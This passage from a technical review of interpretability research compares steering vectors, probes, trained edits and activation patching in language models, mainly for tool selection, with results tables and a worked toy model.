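The tool data allow a more direct comparison, because Wu and colleagues tried several directions for the same switch and moved the state equally far along each. The first was the difference between the two tools' vectors. The second, a Fisher discriminant direction, starts from that difference but gives less weight to directions along which requests for the same tool vary. The third, from Zou and colleagues (2023), is the dominant direction among the differences between individual example states. The fourth is the target tool's vector minus the average of all 15 tool vectors, which can be computed without knowing the source tool.

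The table gives the number of held-out pairs, out of 210, on which the model wrote the target's full name. The middle layer in each case is the peak layer, where steering most outperforms the output direction.

| Model and layer | Plain difference | Fisher | Zou et al. | Target minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, peak | 92 | 112 | 82 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 119 | 115 | 101 | 81 |
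| Qwen 3 4B, peak | 125 | 112 | 123 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 150 | 144 | 148 | 117 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, peak | 52 | 52 | 50 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 123 | 107 | 125 | 98 |

No column is best throughout, so the counts don't justify calling the plain difference the tool's direction rather than the Fisher direction or Zou and colleagues' version. The results were as close in a smaller test on 12 pairs, several of them near-synonyms. The plain difference succeeded in 32, 33 and 28 of 48 trials on the three models, and the Fisher direction in 30, 31 and 25.

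This agreement gives the sceptic only limited support. All these directions come from the same two requests per tool, and the individual differences in Zou and colleagues' method average out to the plain difference. The vectors may therefore be close to one another, which would explain the similar results. Two requests also give a poor estimate of the spread that the Fisher direction depends on, as Wu and colleagues point out.

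Target minus average is more informative because its worse performance shows that behaviour can rule out some candidates. It produces 51–63% as many switches as the plain difference at the peak layers and 68–80% as many at the last layers. A likely reason is that the target tool has to overtake the source tool, and this vector does little to push the state away from the source.

How many explanations an effect on behaviour rules out depends on how finely the effect is measured. On a list of real APIs with three from each subject area, Wu and colleagues built a direction from the averages of whole subject areas, with no information about individual APIs. Across 30 pairs per model, this direction reached the same targets as the steering direction. The three APIs in an area share their first token, and steering once at the last prompt token determines little beyond that token. When the researchers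 steered the last layer at every generated token, the steering direction reached the exact API on 33, 55 and 47 of 90 trials for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, compared with 22, 34 and 21 for the subject-area direction.

### Tests that almost anything can pass

A researcher who trains an edit to produce the desired behaviour has far more freedom than one who tests a simple vector, so success is weaker evidence. A common way to confirm that a component matters is to edit it and check that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit does not show that editing this component was necessary, or that it was the best place to edit.

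In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied Alpaca-7B on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, and selected the 16 heads with the best probes. Steering those heads along the difference between their average activations for truthful and untruthful answers made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads did much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most readers would have concluded from these results that the selected heads represent truthfulness.

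Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edit worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning across all the heads, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these were enough, though none of the five had an accurate probe. They think the selected heads had looked special earlier because the probes and the simple vectors came from the same data.

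Each edit is applied only through the chosen head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. It can therefore use information from the other 31, which makes it less local than "a single head" suggests. The original inference still fails, because edits to the selected heads could use the same information. The experiment seems mainly to show where a trained edit can take effect, and to leave open where the model gets its information about truth.

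A similar problem affects interchange interventions, because a researcher first needs a map from hidden states to the variables of the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
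2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

If every input puts the network in a different state, a sufficiently flexible map can assign each state whatever values the algorithm requires. To intervene, the researcher changes one of these values and uses the map to convert the result back into a state that makes the network give the predicted answer. The researcher then credits the network with a result that comes from the map's flexibility.

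In practice, even the fifth assumption was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of several sizes on completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interventions agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, agreement came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model learned the task.

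The choice of map also changed where a variable appeared to be. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps did almost equally well at every layer. A claim that a concept appears at a certain layer is therefore also a claim about the kind of map that can find it. However, every kind of map, including the flexible ones, stayed at about 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first input. Sutter and colleagues think that a larger map would have been needed.

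Tool vectors give a researcher much less freedom than trained edits do, because they are not trained to produce a switch. The results on trained edits are therefore a stronger objection to methods that search for a successful intervention than to tool vectors.

### Stating the assumptions

When several causes could explain an effect, economists are expected to state the assumptions they need to single one out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. They say activation patching depends on three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate normally dormant pathways, and that the output measure reflects the property of interest. A patch can have a large effect even if all three are false.

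Lin and Liu audited ten papers they had chosen to cover several methods. A single coder found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to justify a causal claim, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a measure such as effect size as causal support without stating what would justify doing so, and three did this in part. The other two kept the measure separate from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

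A second audit, of 30 papers by two coders, found the same substitution in 19 or 26 of them, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu consider the absence of a dedicated section in all 30 papers their most robust finding. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find such a section in the main text. Only the ten-paper audit provides evidence on that point, and Lin and Liu rightly rely more on the logic of causal claims than on the counts.

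Lin and Liu propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports the claim. The main text should list the assumptions and, for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against it. The paper should also discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu would exempt work that describes its results without causal language, and they accept that these statements could become boilerplate unless reviewers look for substance.

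In tool steering, the claim that a vector switches calls by changing the tool choice assumes that the other things it changes, such as topic, don't cause the switch. If a vector built from topic alone switched as many calls, that would count against the claim. The run that steered once with subject-area averages produced such a result.

### Narrowing the candidates

Many uses of steering don't require a unique vector. An engineer who wants to switch a tool call only needs a vector that works, and adding it causes the switch even if many others would too. Venkatesh and Kurapath agree, and describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". Wang and Veitch also accept that a successful edit shows that editing at that location can change the behaviour, but they object to stronger conclusions. For example, someone who hopes to detect untruthful answers by monitoring a few heads needs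 to know whether the behaviour can change without those heads.

The natural way to defend claims about concepts is to restrict the candidate maps. Sutter and colleagues accept that allowing only linear maps avoids their theorem, and their experiments show that this restriction is useful. But they object that it assumes networks encode information linearly, and some concepts may not be encoded that way. Requiring linearity also doesn't answer the null-space argument, which is already about linear edits. In the toy model, every equivalent edit just adds a vector.

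Testing on held-out requests is necessary but not enough to identify a concept. Sutter and colleagues measured their 100% agreement on held-out data, and Venkatesh and Kurapath compared their vectors on new prompts.

Testing in several environments is more promising, because a vector that is equivalent in one may fail in another. Suppose we rename the toy model's search tool, so the old name score no longer counts and the decision score is just 2 × choice. Suppose the model also writes a short description of the request, and this description depends on topic.

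| Vector added to the weather state | Original score | Score after renaming | Topic (−3 before the edit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 1.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| (−4.2, 1.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | −7.2 |
| (0, 0, 2.8) | 0.8 | −2 | −3 |
| (0, 1.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3 |

Renaming rules out the vector that works only through the name. Checking the description rules out the two that also change the topic, as a good specificity control would, so only (0, 1.4, 0) passes both tests.

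Wu and colleagues found that, on a list of five tools, steering directions from English requests switched 9 or 10 out of 10 pairs in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish on all three models they tested. The directions are therefore probably not tied to English wording. They could still be tied to topic, because a question about the weather has the same topic in any language.

Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that varied environments, sparsity or independence between concepts might make a vector identifiable, but say they did not test this. Their trials on new topics and genres changed the prompts but kept the same narrow measure of success, so the results provide little evidence about what a broader set of measures could rule out.

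Specificity controls must be demanding to have this effect. A random vector is too weak a control, and Wang and Veitch's random heads looked like a convincing one only until they received edits as good as those at the selected heads. A fair comparison for a tool direction would be a topic direction of the same length, built from as many requests and tuned with the same care.

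## When a concept can be read but not steered, or steered but not read

A probe and an intervention can give different results on the same state. In the toy model, a probe can read the call from topic, but changing topic doesn't affect the call. Name score is 0 in both tool vectors, so a probe can't read the call from it, yet raising it switches the call. Only choice can be used both to read the call and to change it.

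Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, trace the first kind of disagreement, where a concept can be read but not steered, to work from around 2020. Ravichander and colleagues showed that representations may encode properties irrelevant to the model's task, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the task requires the property. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe detects and measured the change in the model's behaviour. They showed that the probe's accuracy need not track how much the behaviour depends on that information.

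The most natural explanation for these results is that the model doesn't use the information. Recent experiments suggest that the model may instead use the concept, but that the probe has found a direction with little effect.

### Probes that find an ineffective direction

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tried to make models that answer questions about images identify a red flower as blue. For each of six colours, they derived one vector from the direction of a trained probe and another by subtracting the overall average state from the average state for image patches showing that colour. For each of 60 photographs, they steered the model towards each of the five other colours and asked it what colour the object was. The table gives the share of the 300 trials in which the model named the target colour.

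| Vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, leading principal components only | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Average for the colour | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

Someone who had tried only the probes on Qwen and Gemma would have seen 11 successes in 300 and might have concluded that colour plays no causal role in these states. The averages show that this would have been wrong. Results for combinations such as "red square" were similar, with probes succeeding on 0–2% of trials and averages on 78% for Qwen and 75% for Gemma. (On InternVL, the averages managed only 36%, and the restricted probes did better, at 47%.)

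Savietto and colleagues think that the probes learned shortcuts, meaning directions that separate the training images but don't match the way the model represents colour. That may be right, but their comparison also varies the size of the push. With unit vectors a for the old colour and b for the new one, the edit is

h′ = h + (h · a)(b − a).

The edit moves the state in proportion to h · a, which measures how far the state already lies along the old colour's vector. A probe can classify well with a vector that is nearly perpendicular to every state, because its classification depends only on small differences between states. An edit using that vector would hardly move the state. The training images also differed, since the probes came from scenes with several objects and the averages from images with one.

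Shafran and Geva avoid the problem of size by trying 14 strengths for each vector and choosing the best on separate prompts. They trained probes for 50 concepts on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then trained a second set, which they call causal probes, whose vectors had to stay within the 128 directions to which the model's output is most sensitive. This constraint lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. It raised the median steering score, which combines fluency with how strongly the text expresses the concept, by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama.

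So nearly all the information that the ordinary probes read was also available along directions that affect the output. Their training rewards only correct classification, so it did not favor those directions. The difference between averages often steered about as well as the causal probes, even without their constraint. This is some reassurance about tool vectors, which are also averages.

### What limits the effect of a push

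Shafran and Geva also explain why a direction may have little effect in a given context. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. For a small push v, the change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

J is again the matrix of rates at which the token scores change with the state. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the scores. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the concept's current probability q, because σ(r) = √(q(1 − q)). The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over the others.

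Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a push raises the score of "search" by 0.1. The formula then reduces to 0.1 × q(1 − q). If "search" starts at 50%, its probability rises by 2.5 percentage points. If it starts at 0.1%, the same push along the same direction adds about 0.01 percentage points, 250 times less.

Shafran and Geva measured how much each factor matters by adding difference-of-averages vectors to states from 16,000 passages of web text. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Alignment also varied greatly between contexts. On most of the models, the most effective directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine below 0.2, so a vector that fails on one request may work on another.

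The position of the edit matters for the same reason. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a vector for green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and only 0.14 at the last word. Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the answer as pushing at the last word, even though "green" comes seven tokens earlier.

This account defines a concept by the words that express it. That works for a colour, but a tool would be defined by its name, so steering could score highly on all three factors without changing which tool the model chooses.

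### Concepts that are not yet in the output's terms

Whether a concept can be both read and steered can also depend on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a linear probe classified Gemma 2 2B's states with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The tasks had one-word answers, such as completing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Billa proposes using the logit lens to predict where steering will work. If the lens picks out the right answer at some layer, adding a difference of averages at that layer should change the answer.

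A concept's best logit-lens accuracy predicted its largest steering effect well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 pairs of answer classes on five models. Part of that correlation comes from concepts with both values near zero. Without them, it was about 0.5 on two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 on the other three. In a demonstration that steered prompts about London towards "Paris", the layer chosen this way worked on two models, while the middle layer, a common default, failed on both.

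Billa distinguishes concepts that are absent from a layer, concepts that are present but not aligned with the output, and concepts that are aligned with it. The second category is relevant here, but the evidence for which concepts belong in it is mixed. To show that a concept is present, Billa trained a small neural network to correct the state so that the output weights would give the right answer. On geography questions this network reached 100% accuracy, although Gemma answered only 60% correctly. The network has about 2.4 million weights, so it may well have learned some of the answers itself, which is the problem that control tasks address. The linear probe is better evidence that the concepts are present, and it also counts against Billa's description of them as nonlinearly encoded.

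Billa concludes that no steering method can work for absent concepts. That conclusion is too strong if success means changing the next word, because pushing the last layer along a word's output direction raises that word's score, whatever the earlier layers contain.

Steering also does not always require alignment with the output weights. Billa treats the layers after the edit as if they passed the added vector on unchanged, while Shafran and Geva's J accounts for how those layers change it. This difference matters for tool calls because Wu and colleagues found middle layers where the steering direction switches more calls than the output direction does.

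Two exceptions in Billa's data show how the factors can help diagnose a failure. Steering a number's parity raised the probability of "odd" by only 0.003. This was a failure of alignment, since "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens the steering direction favoured when Billa passed it through the output weights. Steering gender raised the probability of "she" by 0.012, which Billa attributes to a starting probability of about 0.4 that left little room for improvement. But at 0.4, responsiveness is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49, almost the maximum of 0.5, so the small effect must have another cause.

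### Components that drive a task without encoding it cleanly

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports the opposite disagreement. In its experiments, the model sees a few examples of a relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, and has to continue the pattern. The experiments cover seven relations, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

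Opiełka and colleagues ranked every attention head in two ways. For the causal ranking, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, patched in the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the right answer. For the other, they compared the head's outputs across all pairs of prompts. A head scored highly if prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs regardless of format. The table shows how many heads the two rankings share, and the last column gives the overlap expected if the rankings were unrelated.

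| Model | Shared in the top 20 | Shared in the top 100 | Expected in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The paper's main finding is that the heads at the top of each list are mostly different. But the top 100 heads in each overlap about three times as much as expected by chance on three of the models, and more than six times as much on Qwen 2.5 72B, so causal importance and a stable encoding are related.

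Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives two vectors for each relation, a function vector from the causal heads and a concept vector from the others. Opiełka and colleagues tested both on prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of translation into French. On one prompt ending with "salty", Llama 70B without steering gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French word and 2% to "sweet". A function vector for antonyms taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French questions raised the beginnings of French antonyms instead, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vector raised "sweet" by 49 points when taken from English questions, 54 when taken from French questions and 35 when taken from multiple-choice questions.

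The function vectors clearly change behaviour, but they carry something closer to "antonym, in this format" than to "antonym". Testing them in only one format would not have shown this. Within a format, the causal heads still encode the relation reliably, so it can be read from them. The stability score compares whole outputs, so a large difference in format can hide a smaller component that is the same in every format, much as topic dominates the distance between the toy model's tool vectors. A probe trained on several formats might find that component.

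Concept vectors have the opposite weakness, because they do almost nothing when the prompt contains no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the vectors can strengthen a task the model is already doing but cannot start one. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

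Arad and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between sparse autoencoder features that respond to a concept in the input and those that change the output. A feature is usually named after the texts that activate it, so its name is a poor guide to what will happen when a researcher increases its activation.

### A need for tools that the model doesn't act on

*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does in tool calling. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe at layer 18 separated requests that need a tool from those that don't with an AUROC of 0.9996, but the model called a tool for only 11% of the requests that needed one. Wang and colleagues call this the "Lazy Agent" failure and describe the model as knowing what to do without doing it.

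They then steered the model at that layer with a vector equal to the average state for requests that need a tool minus the average for the rest, adjusted for the kind of task. The program added the vector if a probe predicted with high confidence that the request needed a tool, and subtracted it if the probe predicted the opposite with high confidence. The published rates correspond to the following counts for 96 requests of each kind.

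| Condition | Calls when a tool was needed | Calls when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 |
| Vector with the sign set by the probe | 34 | 5 |
| Vector always added | 35 | 48 |
| Random vector | 10 | 8 |

Without steering, the model's tool calls had almost no connection with whether it needed a tool. It called tools slightly more often when it didn't need them, so "lazy" is a misleading description. In the third row, the vector makes calls more likely for every kind of request, with a larger increase for requests that don't need a tool. The improvement in the second row therefore depends on the researchers' probe, which determines when the vector is applied. It doesn't show that the model has begun to act on its own representation of the need.

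It is also uncertain whether the model has such a representation. Wang and colleagues built the two groups by filtering public datasets, so the wording alone may separate them, and a text-only baseline would show how well. They also counted a call only if the output contained one particular marker, so they would have missed calls in other formats. The experiment does establish that layer 18 contains information about the need and that the model's calls hardly reflect it.

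### Successful steering beside untidy geometry

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite, that steering worked better than the geometry suggested. Their five models begin each step of an answer with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Search" or "Code". They averaged the states at the marker before reasoning headings, subtracted the average at the marker before tool headings, and added the difference when the model was about to write a new heading. This lowered the number of tool calls in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On mathematics, Mistral-Small's average fell from 1.55 calls per question to 0.13. Removing the states' component along the same vector raised the number in all 15 combinations.

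The cosines between this vector and the states just before a tool call were widely spread and fell into two clusters. If one direction encoded the decision cleanly, those states should all point away from the vector. Different tools also had largely different internal signatures. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because tools exist only in the prompt, whereas a concept like sentiment is stored in the weights. But the 15 tools in Wu and colleagues' main list also exist only in the prompt, and the nearest tool vector was almost always the right one.

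A simpler explanation is that an average difference can steer the model without resembling a typical state. The vector's construction guarantees only that the tool headings used to build it lie further along it, on average, than the reasoning headings do. If a model calls a tool in two kinds of situation, the states may form two clusters while adding the average difference still pushes both across the threshold. The effect of that push depends on the later layers, which don't require the states to form a single cluster.

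The vector seems to change more than the decision to call a tool. On questions about current facts, accuracy fell by 9 to 15 percentage points on every model, whether the intervention lowered or raised the number of calls. Missing tool calls can't explain the drop for Mistral-Nemo, where adding the vector left the number of calls almost unchanged (1.19 before and 1.20 after) but accuracy fell from 59% to 47%.

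### Replacing doubtful calls

If a model's hidden states held a better choice of tool than the one it writes, we should be able to correct its calls by reading those states. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared the state before each call with every tool vector and used the gap between the two highest cosine similarities as a measure of confidence. In the first version of their paper, two Gemma models made 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls on the requests with the smallest gaps as on those with the largest.

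In the revision, the gap distinguished errors from correct answers on BFCL with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, based on only 10 to 19 errors per model. Most of this result had little to do with the model. Some BFCL tools had no example requests, so their vectors were built from descriptions instead. Nearly all the errors fell on lists where at least two tools did have examples, and knowing only whether a list was of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. On MetaTool, where every tool has examples, the gap at the last layer was more useful for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B (0.75 and 0.80) but nearly useless for Qwen 3 4B (0.53).

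The researchers then replaced the 10% of BFCL calls with the smallest gaps by the tool that the readout preferred.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls corrected | Calls spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.2% | 92.5% | 1 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.0% | 93.8% | 5 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 92.5% | 1 | 26 |

Replacing the same number of calls at random would have done less harm. The readout is least reliable when the gap is small, and the procedure used it on exactly those calls. Replacing more calls did more harm. In live airline conversations, where the readout could replace any call, five models together completed 33 of 100 tasks instead of 45, although no single model's change was statistically significant.

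The tool vectors that switch calls when added to a state read poorly because reading with a vector gives most weight to whatever varies most, while steering works only through the parts that affect the output. In the toy model, the state that misled a linear probe, (−3, 1, 0), also misleads the cosine readout. Its cosine is 0.8 with the weather tool's vector and −0.8 with the search tool's, so the readout would replace a search call with a weather call. The difference between the two vectors still steers because it has a component along the choice direction.

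Flagging doubtful calls can still be useful if something better than the readout handles them. When Wu and colleagues passed the 30% of Gemma 3 4B's MetaTool calls flagged as doubtful to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the number of correct calls rose from 711 to 736 out of 995. Using the larger model for every call gave 754.

### Why failed steering does not show absence

Wu and colleagues also tried to change the arguments of a call, for example from Tokyo to Paris, while keeping the tool the same. In 30 trials on Gemma 3 4B, no argument changed. The model still had information about the city, since it kept writing the original one. They had edited only the last token of the prompt, and the model writes the city several tokens later, when its attention heads can read it from the request again.

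Any failure to steer depends on the particular edit and prompt. The vector may point in an ineffective direction, as Savietto and colleagues' probes apparently did, or the push may be too small. The edit may be made at a layer before the model has converted the information into a form that later layers act on, or after it has passed the information to other tokens. The desired output may be too unlikely in that context for a moderate push to produce. The model may also use the concept only together with something the prompt lacks.

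Counting only completed switches can also hide a real effect. In the toy model, steering at a strength of 0.4 moves the weather state's score from −2 to −0.4, most of the way to a search call, but the model still makes a weather call. Reporting the logit gap along with the switches would show this shift.

A failed edit is informative when a similar edit succeeds. In the colour experiment, edits using the averages changed the reported colour, so the problem was with the probes' vectors or the size of their push. To test a claim that the model doesn't use a concept at all, removing the information is better than adding more of it. Even then, other components may compensate for the removal, as in the Hydra effect.

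### The four combinations

The table shows what each combination of results supports, assuming the probe was tested on held-out requests and the steering was compared with suitable controls.

| Probe | Steering | Toy coordinate | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Choice | The states contain information about the label, and this edit changes the behaviour |
| Works | Fails | Topic | The information is present; whether the model uses it is open |
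| Fails | Works | Name score | The output responds to this push; the model's own states may not vary in this way |
| Fails | Fails | None | These two methods found nothing at this layer and token |

When a probe can read a concept but steering fails, the results show only that the information is present in the model. Wang and colleagues go further and say the model "knows" something it doesn't act on, but that claim requires evidence that the information reflects more than the wording of the request. Showing that the model doesn't use the information would require an experiment that removes it.

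When steering works and the probe fails, the direction can control the model's behavior but is a poor candidate for its representation of the concept. One example is the randomly chosen attention heads where Wang and Veitch's trained edits worked. However, a failed probe is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. Failure of both methods is the least informative result, because each failure has many possible causes.

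The best of the four results is a direction that both reads and steers well, but the two successes can come from different parts of the vector. The toy model's steering direction, (6, 2, 0), separates the two tools mainly through its topic component but switches calls only through its choice component. A researcher who found that it reads and steers well might conclude that it carries one concept. Requests whose topic suggests one tool while the model calls the other would expose the mistake, because the vector would still steer those calls but reading along it would give the wrong tool.

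## Whether edited states tell us about the states a model produces by itself

Patching along a direction that mixes two components can switch the model's output even when patching along either component alone would not. The patch can do this through a pathway the model doesn't use when it runs normally.

The toy model shows how. Take the direction that mixes topic and name score equally, v = (1, 0, 1)/√2. Patching along a direction copies only the state's position on it and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

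h′ = h + ((h_search − h_weather) · v) v.

The two states differ by (6, 2, 0), whose dot product with v is 6/√2, so the patch adds (3, 0, 3). The weather state becomes (0, −1, 3), its decision score is −2 + 3 = 1, and the model calls search.

Copying topic alone leaves the score at −2. Copying name score alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both states. Copying the mixture changes the score because the difference in topic sets the size of the change, and part of that change is applied to name score. This gives a name score of 3, which neither request produces.

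Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, topic is causally disconnected because no change to it affects the output, and name score is dormant because it could affect the output but hardly varies in ordinary runs.

### The illusion in GPT-2

They looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8, which lies between the two sets of heads, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

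Makelov and colleagues searched inside that layer with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect. The layer turns 3,072 internal activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' scores each patch removed, where 100% means the scores became equal.

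| What they patched | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction inside the feed-forward layer removed almost half the gap, while patching the whole layer slightly widened it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for that test the researchers removed whatever the three main name-copying heads cannot read.)

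When random numbers replaced the feed-forward layer's weights, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect, so its success is weak evidence of anything the layer had learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The layer's input contains the signal, so its activations vary with the signal, and its output weights can push the residual stream in almost any direction. This is a good argument, but they demonstrated the effect in only two settings, name copying and factual recall.

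### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that hidden states normally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. Several of them developed distributed alignment search, and they regard the disputed directions as discoveries about distributed representations.

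Their main example is a small network from the original paper. It turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. Everyone agrees that the third entry carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction gives 5. Patching along the remainder alone gives 1.8, only 20% of the change, so the direction appears to fail the test even though the test's inventors consider it faithful.

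That result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so the faithful direction passes. But the illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, passes too, because the network has a single output, so only one direction affects it and every remainder must lie along that direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 outputs, so a direction can fail the test there, and the trained direction did fail.

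The reply's objections to the evidence are stronger. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can remove half the gap while barely changing the probabilities, for example by lowering the right answer's from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so removing half the gap is a large effect for one component. On factual recall, the original experiments trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Patching along a direction found that way may only make the model give the other prompt's answer.

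The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching along a trained direction gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer.

How to describe the geometry is still disputed. In the toy model, patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 adds 3 to the decision score, and patching along (1, 0, −1)/√2 subtracts 3. An ordinary change from a weather request to a search request moves the state along both directions, so the effects cancel. We can say either that the state contains two directions that influence the choice of tool and whose effects always cancel, or that topic has no influence. Makelov and colleagues prefer the simpler description because near-perfect cancellation in successive layers would be surprising. They concede that their small network can be rewritten in rotated coordinates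 so that the illusory direction looks like the faithful one.

The choice of description makes little difference to a claim about how the model chooses a tool. Under either description, the two contributions cancel out in an unedited run, so patching along only one of them doesn't explain the tool call.

### Patching the natural difference between two requests

In the revision of their work on tool calling, Wu and colleagues tested how much of a natural difference between two states lies along the steering direction. They took two prompts of equal length that call different tools and subtracted one prompt's state at the last token from the other's. They then added all or part of this difference to the first run. The steering direction came from other requests. They excluded pairs with an original logit gap below 1, which left 16 to 24 pairs per model.

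The table shows the average percentage of the gap that each edit recovered at some of the tested layers. The random direction has the same length as the part along the steering direction.

| Layer | Whole difference | Part along steering direction | Remainder | Random direction | Length along steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 16 | 31 | 11 | 15 | 1 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 76 | 35 | 20 | −1 | 67% |
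| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 100 | 48 | 48 | −3 | 65% |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 70 | 52 | 24 | 1 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 100 | 66 | 33 | 5 | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 68 | 42 | 27 | 0 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 100 | 72 | 29 | 5 | 80% |

Across 29 layers in five models, the part of the difference along the steering direction recovered 30–84% of what the whole difference recovered, and the remainder recovered 17–49%. The steering direction therefore captures a substantial part of what distinguishes two real requests, but the models also respond to differences outside that direction.

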